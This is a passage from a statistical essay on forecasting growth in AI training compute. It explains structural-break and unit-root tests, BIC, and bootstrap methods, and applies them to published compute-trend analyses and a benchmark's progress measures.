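| 100% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10³³ |

Even a 20% chance of a random walk widens the interval from ±1.3 to about ±1.9 orders of magnitude. When the chance of a random walk is low, the combined interval is also wider than the average of the two endpoints would suggest, because most of the extreme outcomes come from the random walk.

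The tests are of little help in choosing these probabilities. Suppose a forecaster initially considers a random walk and a fixed trend equally likely, and the test rejects 5% of random walks and 15% of fixed trends with independent deviations. A rejection would raise the probability of a fixed trend from 50% to 75%, and a failure to reject would lower it only to 47%. If half of each deviation remains after a year, the test rejects only 7% or 8% of fixed trends, and a rejection raises the probability to about 60%. The rejection in the worked example is even weaker evidence, because measurement error makes false rejections more common and moving one announcement by a month reverses the result.

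The probabilities therefore have to come mostly from other sources. One is Farmer and Lafond's pooled hindcasts for 53 technologies, which favour long-lasting shocks, though for unit costs rather than compute. Podivinsky and King also mention the econometrician Bruce Hansen's suggestion that adding related variables to the regression can greatly increase a test's power. Chip spending and data-centre capacity are natural candidates. A jump in training compute that coincides with a jump in capacity is more likely to last. But each added variable uses up a degree of freedom, so with six annual observations a forecaster would have to judge this for individual training runs instead of estimating it in a regression.

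## Testing for a change in the growth rate

All the forecasts so far, except the one from the model with a wandering growth rate, assume one average rate for the whole series. If the growth rate changed partway through, a single line averages the old and new rates and extends that average to 2030. Break tests compare the single line with a trend that changes at some date. The tests below assume that deviations from the trend fade, as they do around a fixed line.

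### Kinks and jumps

Let T be the date of the break. If the slope changes but the line stays connected, the trend has a kink:

y_t = a + b·t + c·max(t − T, 0) + u_t

The term max(t − T, 0) is zero until the break and then counts the years since. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. If the level also shifts, by an amount d, the trend has a jump:

y_t = a + b·t + d·D_t + c·max(t − T, 0) + u_t

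where D_t is 0 up to the break and 1 afterwards. This is equivalent to fitting two unconnected lines.

| Trend | Coefficients | With an estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2 | – |
| Kink | 3 | 4 |
| Jump | 4 | 5 |

Training compute could change its growth rate or jump to a new level. If new data centres started to take longer to build, growth would slow. If companies permanently gave training a larger share of their chips, compute would jump and then grow at its old rate. A test that compares one line with two separate lines can detect either change, so it can find a break even when the growth rate is the same on both sides.

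In the worked example, fitting separate lines to 2020–2022 and 2023–2025 gives growth of 3.0x and 3.2x a year. Both are below the single line's 4.1x because about half an order of magnitude of the rise appears as a jump between the two lines in mid-2023. A connected line with a kink at that date gives 4.0x a year before it and 4.3x after. Extended to the end of 2030, the kinked line reaches 5.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while the later of the two separate lines reaches only 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

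### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. The analyst fits the trend with and without the break and compares the sums of squared residuals:

F = ((SSR₀ − SSR₁)/k) / (SSR₁/(n − m))

SSR₀ comes from the single line and SSR₁ from the model with the break. Here k is the number of coefficients that may change, and m is the total number of coefficients in the model with the break.

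For the worked example, SSR₀ is 0.332. The two separate lines leave 0.077 and 0.167, so SSR₁ is 0.244. With k = 2, n = 6 and m = 4,

F = (0.088/2)/(0.244/2) = 0.36

If there were no break, F would be at least this large 73% of the time. Rejecting the single line at the 5% level would require F to exceed 19, so fitting two lines would have to reduce the squared error by more than 95%.

Such a test would miss most real changes. Suppose compute grew 5x a year, the scatter was 0.29 orders of magnitude, as in the fitted line, and the analyst knew that growth had changed midway through the six years. If the growth factor halved to 2.5x, the test with two lines would detect the change 8% of the time, and a test for a kink would detect it 12% of the time. If growth stopped, the detection rates would be 18% and 39%. The kink test does better because it estimates one fewer coefficient.

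A change is much easier to detect in a longer series. With sixteen annual observations and the same independent scatter, the kink test would detect a halving of the growth rate at the midpoint about 99% of the time, because the two slopes have eight years on each side of the kink to diverge.

The F statistic also assumes equal scatter on both sides of the break. In his lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) prefers the related Wald statistic, which can allow the scatter to differ. That would suit training compute, since estimates may have become less accurate as companies disclosed less. But the scatter must then be estimated separately on each side, and a side with three observations has only one degree of freedom left for this after fitting a line.

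The break date being tested has to be chosen independently of the compute data. An analyst who tests for a break in 2020 because GPT-3 appeared that year has already used the data to choose the date, since GPT-3 is famous partly for its size.

### Searching for an unknown date

Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 calculating the statistic at every admissible break date and taking the largest value. The usual critical values don't apply to this maximum, because each additional date is another chance for noise to look like a break. The tests at different dates also share most of their data, so analysts can't treat them as independent.

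Donald Andrews worked out the general large-sample theory in 1993. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives more accurate critical values from 100,000 simulations. The table compares the 2003 values at the 5% level with those for a known date. The percentages show the trimming, which is how much of the series the search leaves out at each end. The last column comes from *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors* (Kurozumi, 2014).

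| Coefficients that may change | Known date | Search, 15% trimming | Search, 5% trimming | Search, 5% trimming, with a time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 | 9.71 | – |
| 2 | 5.99 | 11.72 | 12.80 | 13.70 |

These critical values are for the Wald statistic, which in this simple case is about k times F, where k is the number of coefficients tested. An analyst testing two coefficients therefore has to halve the values before comparing them with F. Searching a long series for a change in one coefficient with a threshold of 3.84 instead of 8.68 would find a break in roughly a third of series that have none.

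Andrews's critical values apply only when the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample, and a time trend doesn't because it rises steadily. Kurozumi's critical value for a line whose level and slope can both change is about 7% higher than Andrews's with the same trimming. Using Andrews's table for a compute trend would therefore find somewhat too many breaks. Neither value applies to a connected kink, so an analyst has to simulate the critical value for that case.

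All these values also apply only to long series. Hansen gives the example of a seven-coefficient model of American GDP, fitted to quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, for which large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008. The series had about 200 observations, yet a bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

For a short annual series, one can at least put bounds on the critical value. Sixteen observations with at least three on each side of the break leave eleven candidate dates. The lower bound is F = 3.9, the 5% critical value for a test of two separate lines at one known date. Dividing the 5% equally among the eleven dates gives the upper bound of 8.7, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% however strongly the results at different dates are correlated.

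### Trimming and the end of the series

Hansen recommends leaving out 15% of the observations at each end, because estimates from very short segments are misleading. Trimming less adds dates to the search and raises the critical value. In the worked example, 15% is less than one observation, but each side needs at least three because a line fits two points exactly and leaves no residual. The middle is therefore the only possible break date, and the largest F is the 0.36 already calculated.

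Trimming excludes the most recent dates, which matter most to a forecaster. If growth changed at the start of 2025, a search of annual data could not consider that date until the end of 2027. Hansen describes a test by Andrews for such cases, which compares the residuals of the last few observations with those of every earlier run of the same length. Testing the last two years against fourteen earlier ones gives thirteen comparisons, so the p-value moves in steps of about 8 percentage points. It falls below 5% only if the last two years fit worse than every earlier pair of consecutive years.

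### How well the data locate a break

The estimated break date is the one that gives the smallest sum of squared residuals, but that sum may be only slightly smaller than the sums for other dates. If the search in the worked example allowed two-point segments, breaks after 2021, 2022 and 2023 would give sums of 0.276, 0.244 and 0.219. No date stands out, as one would expect if there were no break.

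Even a real break can be hard to date. In the standard theory, only observations near the break help to locate it (Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*). A longer series therefore locates the break more precisely as a fraction of the sample, but does not narrow down the year.

The usual confidence interval for the break date, developed by Jushan Bai, is too narrow when the break is small. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed an alternative with more accurate coverage, but it sometimes includes the entire sample. In Hansen's GDP example, the estimated date is the last quarter of 1980. Bai's 90% interval runs from spring 1979 to spring 1982, while the alternative runs from spring 1981 to spring 2011 and excludes the estimate. Casini and Perron say the approximation behind Bai's method works poorly for a change in the slope of a trend, so neither interval is a safe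 choice for training compute.

### More than one break

Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the search to several breaks. Their method fits each segment between breaks separately and chooses the break dates that minimise the total squared error. Trying every combination of dates becomes impractical in a long series, so Bai and Perron (2003) used an algorithm that fits each possible segment only once. It then finds the best division of the series up to each date and extends it one segment at a time. Sixteen observations give at most 136 segments to fit, however many breaks the analyst allows.

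To choose the number of breaks, the analyst can test no breaks against one, then one against two, and stop when a test doesn't reject. If two changes partly cancel, such as a slowdown followed by a recovery, the first test may miss both. A double-maximum test avoids this by comparing no breaks with any number up to a stated limit. *mbreaks package* describes R software that runs both procedures.

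In many regressions, an analyst can find one break, hold it fixed and then look for the next. Casini and Perron cite a proof by Yang that this shortcut fails for breaks in a linear trend, so the analyst has to estimate the break dates together. Kurozumi's 5% critical value rises from 13.70 for one break to 24.78 for two. Fitting three separate lines to sixteen observations leaves ten degrees of freedom, before accounting for the estimated dates. The worked example has too few points to test for a second break, since three lines through two points each would fit it perfectly.

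### Choosing by BIC

Many analysts compare trends by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead of testing. For a least-squares fit it is

BIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + p·ln(n)

where p is the number of parameters and lower scores are better. The first term rewards a close fit and the second penalises extra parameters. In the worked example, the single line scores −13.8. Two lines score −10.3 when the date counts as a parameter, so BIC keeps the single line.

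BIC can compare models with any number of kinks and jumps on one scale, but its usual penalty is too small for a break date. Even when there is no break, choosing the best of many possible dates can improve the fit much more than adding an ordinary coefficient whose true value is zero.

The next table covers the case of sixteen observations and two separate lines. It shows how large F has to be for the model with a break to have the lower BIC, and how often noise alone would produce an F that large at any one date.

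| Penalty for the date | BIC prefers a break if F exceeds | False alarms at one date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 12.5% |
| One parameter | 4.1 | 4.4% |
| Three parameters | 8.3 | 0.6% |

When a search covers eleven possible break dates, the usual practice of counting the date as one parameter gives a total false-alarm rate far above 4.4%. Counting it as three keeps the rate at or below about 6%. Analysts who report BIC scores for breaks should say how they counted the date. They also need to set a minimum segment length, because a very short segment can be fitted perfectly, and a perfect fit has a BIC of minus infinity and would always be selected.

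### A bootstrap for short series

With few observations, it is better to simulate the critical value than to look it up. The analyst can do this with the actual dates in the series, including any uneven gaps:

1. Fit a single line to the whole series and keep its residuals.
2. Calculate F at every admissible date and record the largest value.
3. Make an artificial series with no break by adding a residual, drawn at random with replacement, to each point on the fitted line.
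4. Search the artificial series in exactly the same way and record its largest F.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

The fourth step matters most because calculating F only at the date found in the real data would leave the search for a break date out of the simulation and make the p-value too small.

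The overall size of the residuals doesn't affect the result, because F is a ratio and doubling them all leaves it unchanged. Their pattern can affect it, because this bootstrap, like Epoch AI's, treats deviations as independent, and it also assumes they have the same spread throughout the series. If real deviations last for several releases, the artificial series will have too few long runs on one side of the line, and a large F will look rarer than it is. With only six observations, there are very few distinct residuals to draw from, so drawing from a normal distribution makes more sense.

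### A break in one measure but not another

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used this procedure on a series about as short as the annual record of training compute. TasteVal is a benchmark of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. In each run, the model under test proposes experiments and another AI model carries them out. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

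Jaffe and Sherburn measured progress in two ways. The compute multiplier compares the computation that the best human attempt and the model needed to reach the same score, so a multiplier of two means the model needed half as much. The performance multiplier compares their final scores, regardless of the computation used. Neither measures training compute, but testing for a change in the growth rate poses the same statistical problem.

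The trends were fitted to 17 models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. The search for a change in the growth rate covered every release date with at least three models on each side, and it was repeated on 3,000 series resampled from the residuals of the single-line fit.

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date with the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
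| Bootstrap p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 after | 14.6 months throughout |

The break falls on the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The doubling time drops from 14.0 months before the break to 3.0 months after it, which raises annual growth from 1.8x to 16x. The 95% interval for the doubling time after the break is 1.7 to 5.0 months, or growth of about 5x to 130x a year. The acceleration is much better established than the new rate, because the later segment covers less than a year.

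The date of the break is uncertain as well. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the benchmark's tasks and the runs within each task 1,000 times, and chose the date again each time. The break fell on GPT-5.2's release in 48% of the samples and on GPT-5.4's in another 20%. Holding the date fixed would have narrowed the interval for the doubling time to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

The result held up well under changes to the method. Requiring the two lines to meet at the break gave a median doubling time of 2.5 months, so the faster growth does not depend on allowing a jump. Leaving out the two newest models gave 3.0 months, and the break was still significant in 82% of the samples. Plotting the compute multiplier against each model's score on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, instead of its release date, again put the break at GPT-5.2 (p = 0.003).

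The test's weakest assumption is that models deviate from the trend independently of one another. The series includes Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, successive models from one company, which may well share traits that put all three above or below the trend. The p-value is therefore probably too small, but it is far enough below 5% that mild dependence would not raise it above that threshold.

Jaffe and Sherburn describe the performance multiplier as showing no acceleration, but a p-value of 0.12 from 17 models does not establish that. The test could have missed a moderate acceleration, and the largest F falls on the same date as in the other measure. The two measures can also diverge if scores rise slowly late in a run, because a small improvement in the final score can then correspond to a large saving in computation. Reporting only one of the measures would have given a very different impression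 of recent progress.

### Choices made after seeing the plot

A test that searches for the break date corrects for choosing that date, but only if the analyst acknowledges having searched. Picking the year where the line on a chart seems to bend and then running a Chow test for that year is also a search, and the ordinary critical value will then produce false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

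The same problem arises when an analyst chooses which measure to test. For training compute, one could use the largest model, the top five, the top ten or all notable models, and start the series in 2010, 2015 or 2018, which makes twelve possible tests. If they were independent, at least one would find a false break at the 5% level 46% of the time. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but an analyst who reports only the most striking result still overstates the evidence. A simple correction is to require a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. TasteVal's main result would pass a correction for the three searches that Jaffe and Sherburn report.

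The start year is especially important because the first observation strongly affects the early slope. If the data start with an unusually large model, early growth looks slow, and normal growth afterwards can look like an acceleration. Starting just after such a model can have the opposite effect.

The best protection is to fix the series, the start year, the minimum segment length and the type of break before looking at the data. If the analyst has already looked, the bootstrap can include these choices too. For example, an analyst who tried three start years can try all three on every artificial series and keep the largest F, as in the real search. This works for any choice the analyst can write down as a rule, but not for one based on an impression from a chart.

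New data can also reverse a finding. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* examined whether growth in Canada's output per worker had slowed since 1990, and found that the answer varied considerably from year to year as statisticians revised old figures and added new ones. Compute data are at least as open to revision, so an analyst who finds a break should rerun the search whenever Epoch AI changes an estimate near the break date.

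## Why breaks and drifting trends are confused

The unit-root tests described earlier assume a trend without breaks, so an analyst who applies them to a trend with a break will often conclude that the series is a random walk. Break tests assume that deviations from the trend fade. In a random walk they don't, and the analyst will often find a break that isn't there.

### A broken trend that looks like a random walk

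Suppose compute grows 5x a year for eight years and 2.5x a year for the next eight, with no noise. A single line through these sixteen values is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, each by about half an order of magnitude. Each deviation is close to the one before it, so regressing each deviation on the previous one gives r = 0.90. This looks as if 90% of every shock persisted into the next year, although the series contains no shocks.

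Adding independent scatter of 0.29 orders of magnitude, as in the worked example, lowers the estimate of r to about 0.5, but the true value is zero. A longer series increases this error. If both segments double in length, the curve's deviations from the fitted line also double while the scatter stays the same, so the estimate moves closer to one.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, proved that standard tests cannot reject a unit root in such a case, however long the series. He derived new tests that allow one break at a known date, whether or not the series has a unit root. He applied them to the 14 American series in which Nelson and Plosser had found little evidence against unit roots. Allowing for a sudden change of level at the 1929 crash, he rejected the unit root for 11 of them. He also rejected it for quarterly national output after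 the Second World War, allowing for a change of slope at the 1973 oil shock. On this account, only those two events had lasting effects.

As Perron stated, the conclusion depends on treating 1929 and 1973 as events from outside the process that generates ordinary shocks. But an economist in 1989 already knew that output had collapsed after 1929 and slowed after 1973, so the data had influenced the choice of dates.

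Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, estimated the break date from the data and adjusted the critical values for the search. Overall, they found less evidence against the unit root than Perron had. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, reports that the evidence became weaker for many series but stronger for several, including industrial production and both nominal and real national output. Cheung (1994) notes that the economist Lawrence Christiano also found more support for unit roots after correcting for the choice of date. Choosing the dates in advance therefore accounts for only part of Perron's result.

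The Dickey-Fuller test can wrongly reject the unit root when a random walk contains a break. *Spurious rejections by Perron tests* (Kim, Leybourne and Newbold, 1999) showed that putting the break at the wrong date, or overlooking a second one, causes these false rejections for a wider range of true break dates than ignoring breaks does. An analyst who assumes a break in 2020 when growth changed in 2018 may therefore be worse off than one who assumes none.

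Economists still disagree about whether output has a drifting trend or a stable one with breaks, even though they have far more data on output than anyone has on training compute. Kejriwal and Lopez (2011), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, first tested for breaks in output per head in OECD countries, then ran unit-root tests that took the results into account. Unlike earlier studies, they found no evidence against a unit root.

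### A random walk that looks broken

The opposite error is easy to reproduce with a coin. Let log compute rise by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, which is growth of 4x, and add 0.2 for heads or subtract 0.2 for tails. This is a random walk with constant drift and no break. The tosses below are a hand-made example:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
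| Toss | – | H | H | T | H | H | H | T | T | H | T | T |
| Heads minus tails so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Heads happen to come mostly in the first half and tails in the second. Separate lines through years 0–5 and 6–11 give growth of 5.0x and then 3.2x a year, and their squared error is 23% of the single line's. The Chow test for a break between years 5 and 6 gives F = 13.1, compared with a 5% critical value of 4.5, and a p-value of 0.003. Requiring at least three values on each side leaves seven possible break dates, and multiplying the p-value by seven to correct for choosing among them gives about 0.02. The model with the break also has the better BIC, even when the date counts as three parameters.

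An analyst would report a highly significant slowdown that never happened. Extending the second line five years past the end of the data gives a forecast 3.3 times lower than the forecast from a random walk with the average drift. The line's prediction interval would also be far too narrow.

The example is more striking than most random walks, but more than one in ten random walks of this length would give an F at least this large at the midpoint. This happens because shocks accumulate in a random walk, so it drifts slowly away from any line and back. Two lines can follow a slow swing much better than one can. The F test was designed for independent scatter, where a second line barely improves the fit, so the improvement counts as evidence of a break.

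The size of the effect follows from a short formula. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks and n the number of values, the squared residuals of a random walk around a fitted line add up on average to

K²·(n² − 4)/15

If a random walk's steps have standard deviation K, one line fitted to sixteen values leaves an average sum of squared residuals of 16.8K². Two lines fitted to eight values each leave 8.0K² in total. Putting these averages into the Chow formula gives F = 6.6, whereas independent deviations would give 1, and the 5% critical value is 3.9. A test for a break at the midpoint, with the date fixed in advance, would therefore find a false break about half the time. Searching all dates with the strictest critical value for a series of this length, 8.7, would still find a break in at least a quarter of random walks.

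Collecting more data does not stop the test from mistaking a drifting trend for a break. In a long series, fitting two lines instead of one roughly halves the squared error regardless of the series' length, so F grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations, n. In a series of six values, the same calculation gives F = 2.2 against a critical value of 19. The test rarely finds a false break in such a short series, but only because it rarely finds any break at all.

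Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, found in simulations that when a series has a unit root and no break, the estimated break date tends to fall near the middle of the sample. Bai (1998), in *A Note on Spurious Break*, proved this mathematically. The formula above shows why. If a break leaves a share s of a long series on one side, the average squared error of the two lines is proportional to s² + (1 − s)², which is smallest when s is one half. For annual data from 2010 to 2025, the middle is between 2017 and 2018, so a break estimated near that date deserves extra suspicion.

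Choosing the number of breaks with BIC instead of a test has the same problem. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, showed that BIC finds breaks in a series that has a unit root but no breaks. Each part of a random walk is also a random walk, so after one false break, splitting the series again improves the fit in the same way. Nunes et al. also suggest that BIC can approximate what a person would infer from the graph, so an apparent bend in a compute chart is also weak evidence of a break.

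### Tests that allow for either kind of trend

Analysts need to know whether the trend broke before they can test for a unit root, and whether there is a unit root before they can test for a break. Kejriwal and Perron, in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*, call this a circular testing problem. Econometricians have tried to avoid it by using break tests that have about the same false-alarm rate whether or not there is a unit root.

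Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009) combine two tests. One looks for a change of slope in the levels, which is the best approach when deviations are stationary. The other looks for a change in the average of the annual changes, which is best for a random walk. If t₀ and t₁ are the sizes of the two test statistics, the combined statistic has the form

w·t₀ + (1 − w)·m·t₁

The weight w comes from KPSS tests on the levels and on the changes. It approaches one when deviations from the trend fade and zero when they last. The constant m gives the combined statistic the same large-sample critical value in both cases. When the break date is unknown, each test uses the largest value of its statistic over all admissible dates.

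Perron and Yabu (2007), in *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, estimate r and use one regression for both cases. Their procedure, published in a journal in 2009, has four steps:

1. Fit the trend with a break at a given date and estimate r from the residuals, correcting for the tendency of least squares to underestimate it.
2. If the estimate is close enough to one, set it to exactly one. In Kejriwal and Perron's simulations, close enough means within 1/√n.
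3. Subtract r times the previous value from each observation, transform the trend terms in the same way, and calculate the Wald statistic W for the break. With r at zero this uses the levels, and with r at one it uses the annual changes.
4. Repeat this for every admissible date, average exp(W/2) over the dates and take the logarithm.

The averaging in the last step makes the critical values nearly equal for the two kinds of trend. When Kejriwal and Perron extended the method to several breaks, the 5% critical value for a second change of slope, with 15% trimming, was 2.19 for stationary deviations and 2.22 for a random walk. They prefer this method to the weighted average because the weight w is an uncertain estimate, which can reduce the test's power and distort its false-alarm rate.

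### How much data these tests need

Kejriwal and Perron tried the method on simulated series of 120, 240 and 360 observations. The table shows how often it found no break when the slope changed at the midpoint of the series by half the standard deviation of a shock. In the "correlated shocks" column, half of each shock enters the series again one period later.

| Observations | Half of each deviation survives | Random walk | Random walk, correlated shocks |
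|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0% | 32% | 48% |
| 240 | 0% | 6% | 27% |
| 360 | 0% | 1% | 12% |

With K = 0.55, as in the worked example, a slowdown of half a standard deviation is 0.28 orders of magnitude a year, which cuts the growth factor by slightly less than half. If compute follows a random walk, the procedure would miss such a slowdown about a third of the time, even with 120 years of annual data. The correlated case may be more realistic, since Farmer and Lafond's cost hindcasts pointed to correlated shocks.

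A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the test's power in a much shorter series. Suppose an analyst has sixteen annual values and knows that compute follows a random walk and that growth may have changed at the midpoint. The natural test compares the average of the first seven annual changes with that of the last eight. It would detect a halving of the growth factor about 17% of the time. If growth of 5x a year stopped, it would detect the change only about 60% of the time. By comparison, the kink test detected a halving about 99% of the time when the values scattered independently around a fixed line.

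These figures depend on K. If part of K is measurement error and its true value is 0.4, the chance of detecting a halving rises to about 27%. With six values, the chance is below 10% whichever K is used. Perron and Yabu report that their test's power is in many cases already close to what an analyst who knew r could achieve, so better statistical methods cannot raise these chances much.

Small samples also make the choice between the two cases unreliable. With sixteen values, the procedure treats any series with an estimated r above 0.75 as a random walk, although deviations from a fixed trend could easily last that long. With six values, before any bias correction, it would treat every series as stationary, including a true random walk. This is because the residuals of a line fitted to three points always alternate in sign, so after fitting two such lines the estimate of r is below −0.6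 whatever the data.

### Testing a claimed break twice

An analyst who claims a break in training compute should therefore test it against both a straight line and a random walk. The random-walk test needs only a small change to the bootstrap for short series. The analyst subtracts the average annual change from each year's change, draws at random from the resulting shocks, and adds them up year by year along with the average annual change, instead of adding resampled residuals to a fitted line. The rest of the procedure, including the search over dates, stays the same. Repeating the test with r set to 0.5 and 0.8 covers deviations that fade slowly.

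In the coin-toss example, the second test removes most of the evidence for a break. When the test uses annual changes and allows both a jump and a new growth rate between years 5 and 6, the p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.12. In the six-year worked example, neither test gives significant evidence of a break in the middle, with p-values of 0.73 on the levels and 0.60 on the changes. TasteVal's acceleration has passed only the first kind of test, because Jaffe and Sherburn built their artificial series from independent residuals around a single line.

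A break that passes both tests is much stronger evidence of a lasting change in growth than one that passes only the test against a straight line. The latter could reflect either a new growth rate or an unchanged rate with a few lasting shocks. Forecasters should then include both possibilities in the range for 2030, extending the recent slope if the rate is new and returning to the average slope if it is unchanged.

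## What break tests have found in training compute

Researchers have reported four changes in the growth of training compute since 1950: an acceleration around 2010, the arrival of a separate class of very large models in 2015–16, a slowdown at the frontier in 2017 or 2018, and a slowdown among language models in mid-2020. Each finding depends on a different selection of models. None of the published analyses compares its break with a random walk.

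### The acceleration around 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* fitted one line to 19 models from 1952 to 2009 and another to 98 models from 2010 to early 2022. Compute doubled every 21.3 months in the first period and every 5.6 months in the second, so growth rose from about 1.5x to 4.4x a year. The 95% intervals for the doubling times are far apart, at 16 to 31 months for the first period and 5.0 to 6.2 months for the second.

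The researchers chose 2010 as the break date from the history of the field, without searching the data for it. By then, several groups were training neural networks on graphics processors, and specialists in speech recognition were turning to deep learning. Many people date the era from 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet appeared, but starting the second trend line in that year changes the doubling time only to 5.7 months. A date chosen from history does not need the stricter critical values that apply when the date is found by searching the data. However, the choice may not be fully independent of the data, because people who study the history of deep learning already know that its models were large.

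A rough test against a random walk can take its shock size from the annual records for 2010 to 2025, which are tested further below. In those records, compute grew 4.6x a year on average, and the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.62 orders of magnitude. If shocks had been that large since 1952, the difference between the old and new growth rates would have a standard error of about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. The difference is 0.50, or 2.7 standard errors. That is enough to reject a constant drift if the break date was fixed in advance, but slightly less than the 2.9 needed if the date was found by searching the data. The test probably understates the evidence for a break, because a record depends on a single model and is likely to move more erratically than the average of many.

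This is still the best-supported break in the data, and missing it would cause by far the largest forecast error. Extending the old growth rate from 2010 would have underestimated training compute in 2025 by about seven orders of magnitude.

### A separate class of large models

*Compute Trends* also reports that a new trend began in late 2015 with DeepMind's AlphaGo, when large companies started to train models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. It fits separate lines to large-scale and regular-scale models. Compute grew 2.3x a year for the 16 large-scale models (95% interval 1.6x to 3.0x) and about 4.3x a year for the 72 regular-scale models.

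The gap between large-scale models and the rest is weak evidence of a new trend, because the selection rule creates a gap in any data. The large-scale group consists of models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time. If all models were normally distributed around one trend, about 22% of them would pass this threshold, and they would average 1.7 standard deviations more than the rest. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, the standard deviation of notable models around their trend is about 1.8 orders of magnitude. The rule would therefore separate the groups by about three orders of magnitude even if no new class of models existed. *Compute Trends* reports an actual gap of two to three orders of magnitude.

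The researchers applied the upper threshold only to recent models, so the sudden appearance of the second group is partly a result of that choice. They acknowledge that other readings are possible, including one that doesn't split the models into two groups. In that reading, compute grew about 9.5x a year from September 2012 to December 2017 and 6.3x a year afterwards. The intervals for the doubling times are 2.8 to 6.2 months and 3.3 to 7.1 months, which overlap so much that the data are consistent with no change. The same data can therefore be read as showing a jump, a mild slowdown or neither.

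### Lohn's slowdown after 2017

In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) took the compute data that Epoch AI had published by November 2023 and kept only frontier models, those with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record-holder. A line with a kink fitted the data much better than a straight line, with a BIC advantage of 32 points. The brief does not state the growth rates before and after the kink, but Epoch AI places the slowdown after about 2017.

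Lohn also reports odds of one in fifty million that the straight line is the better model. This figure comes from the Akaike information criterion, which is similar to BIC but penalizes extra parameters less. It compares the fit of only two models and assumes that deviations are independent. A random walk could produce similar odds with no change in its drift.

His rule is also very sensitive to a single large model, because each record sets the entry threshold for the models that follow. Older estimates put AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, at around 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If Lohn's data still contained that value, no later model could enter the sample with less than 2 × 10²² FLOP. In Epoch AI's current table, no model reached that level until September 2019. The sample would then have a very high point in 2017, a gap of almost two years, and then several lower points, a pattern that a kinked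 line fits well.

As further evidence of slowing, Lohn notes that the gaps between GPT models lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Release dates alone don't show how fast compute grew, but the estimates from Epoch AI do:

| Step | Increase in compute | Time between releases | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 106x | 8 months | about 730x a year |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 163x | 15 months | about 53x a year |
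| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68x | 34 months | about 4.5x a year |

The series did slow down enormously, but mainly because GPT-3 had caught up with the frontier.

### Epoch AI's search for breaks

The most thorough published search for breaks is Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which uses data to May 2024. Epoch AI compared a single line with a kink, a jump and a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate keeps rising. For the kink and the jump, it chose the break date with the lowest BIC, requiring at least ten AI models on each side. It repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 bootstrap samples of the AI models and also measured prediction error by ten-fold cross-validation.

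The next table gives the results for the kink and the jump. A negative BIC difference favours the break. The analysis labels the intervals for recent growth as 90% in its tables but 80% in the accompanying text.

| Models counted | Break | BIC difference from one line | Samples preferring the break | Recent growth (interval) | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | Kink | −37.9 | 100% | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | January 2018 |
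| | Jump | −44.2 | 100% | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | June 2018 |
| Top 10, without them | Kink | −20.9 | 100% | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 |
| | Jump | −19.2 | 100% | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | August 2018 |
| Top 10 language models since June 2017 | Kink | −14.9 | 98% | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | June 2020 |
| | Jump | −15.5 | 98% | 6.7x (3.5x to 9.3x) | June 2020 |
| All notable models | Kink | +6.2 | 42% | 5.6x (3.9x to 107,494x) | December 2018 |
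| | Jump | +9.5 | 46% | 4.6x (2.4x to 1.6 × 10⁸x) | December 2018 |

The hyperbolic curve had a worse BIC than the single line in every group. For the frontier, Epoch AI prefers the kinked fit that excludes the AlphaGo models, in which growth slows to 4.2x a year after 2018. A single line through the same models gives 5.3x a year.

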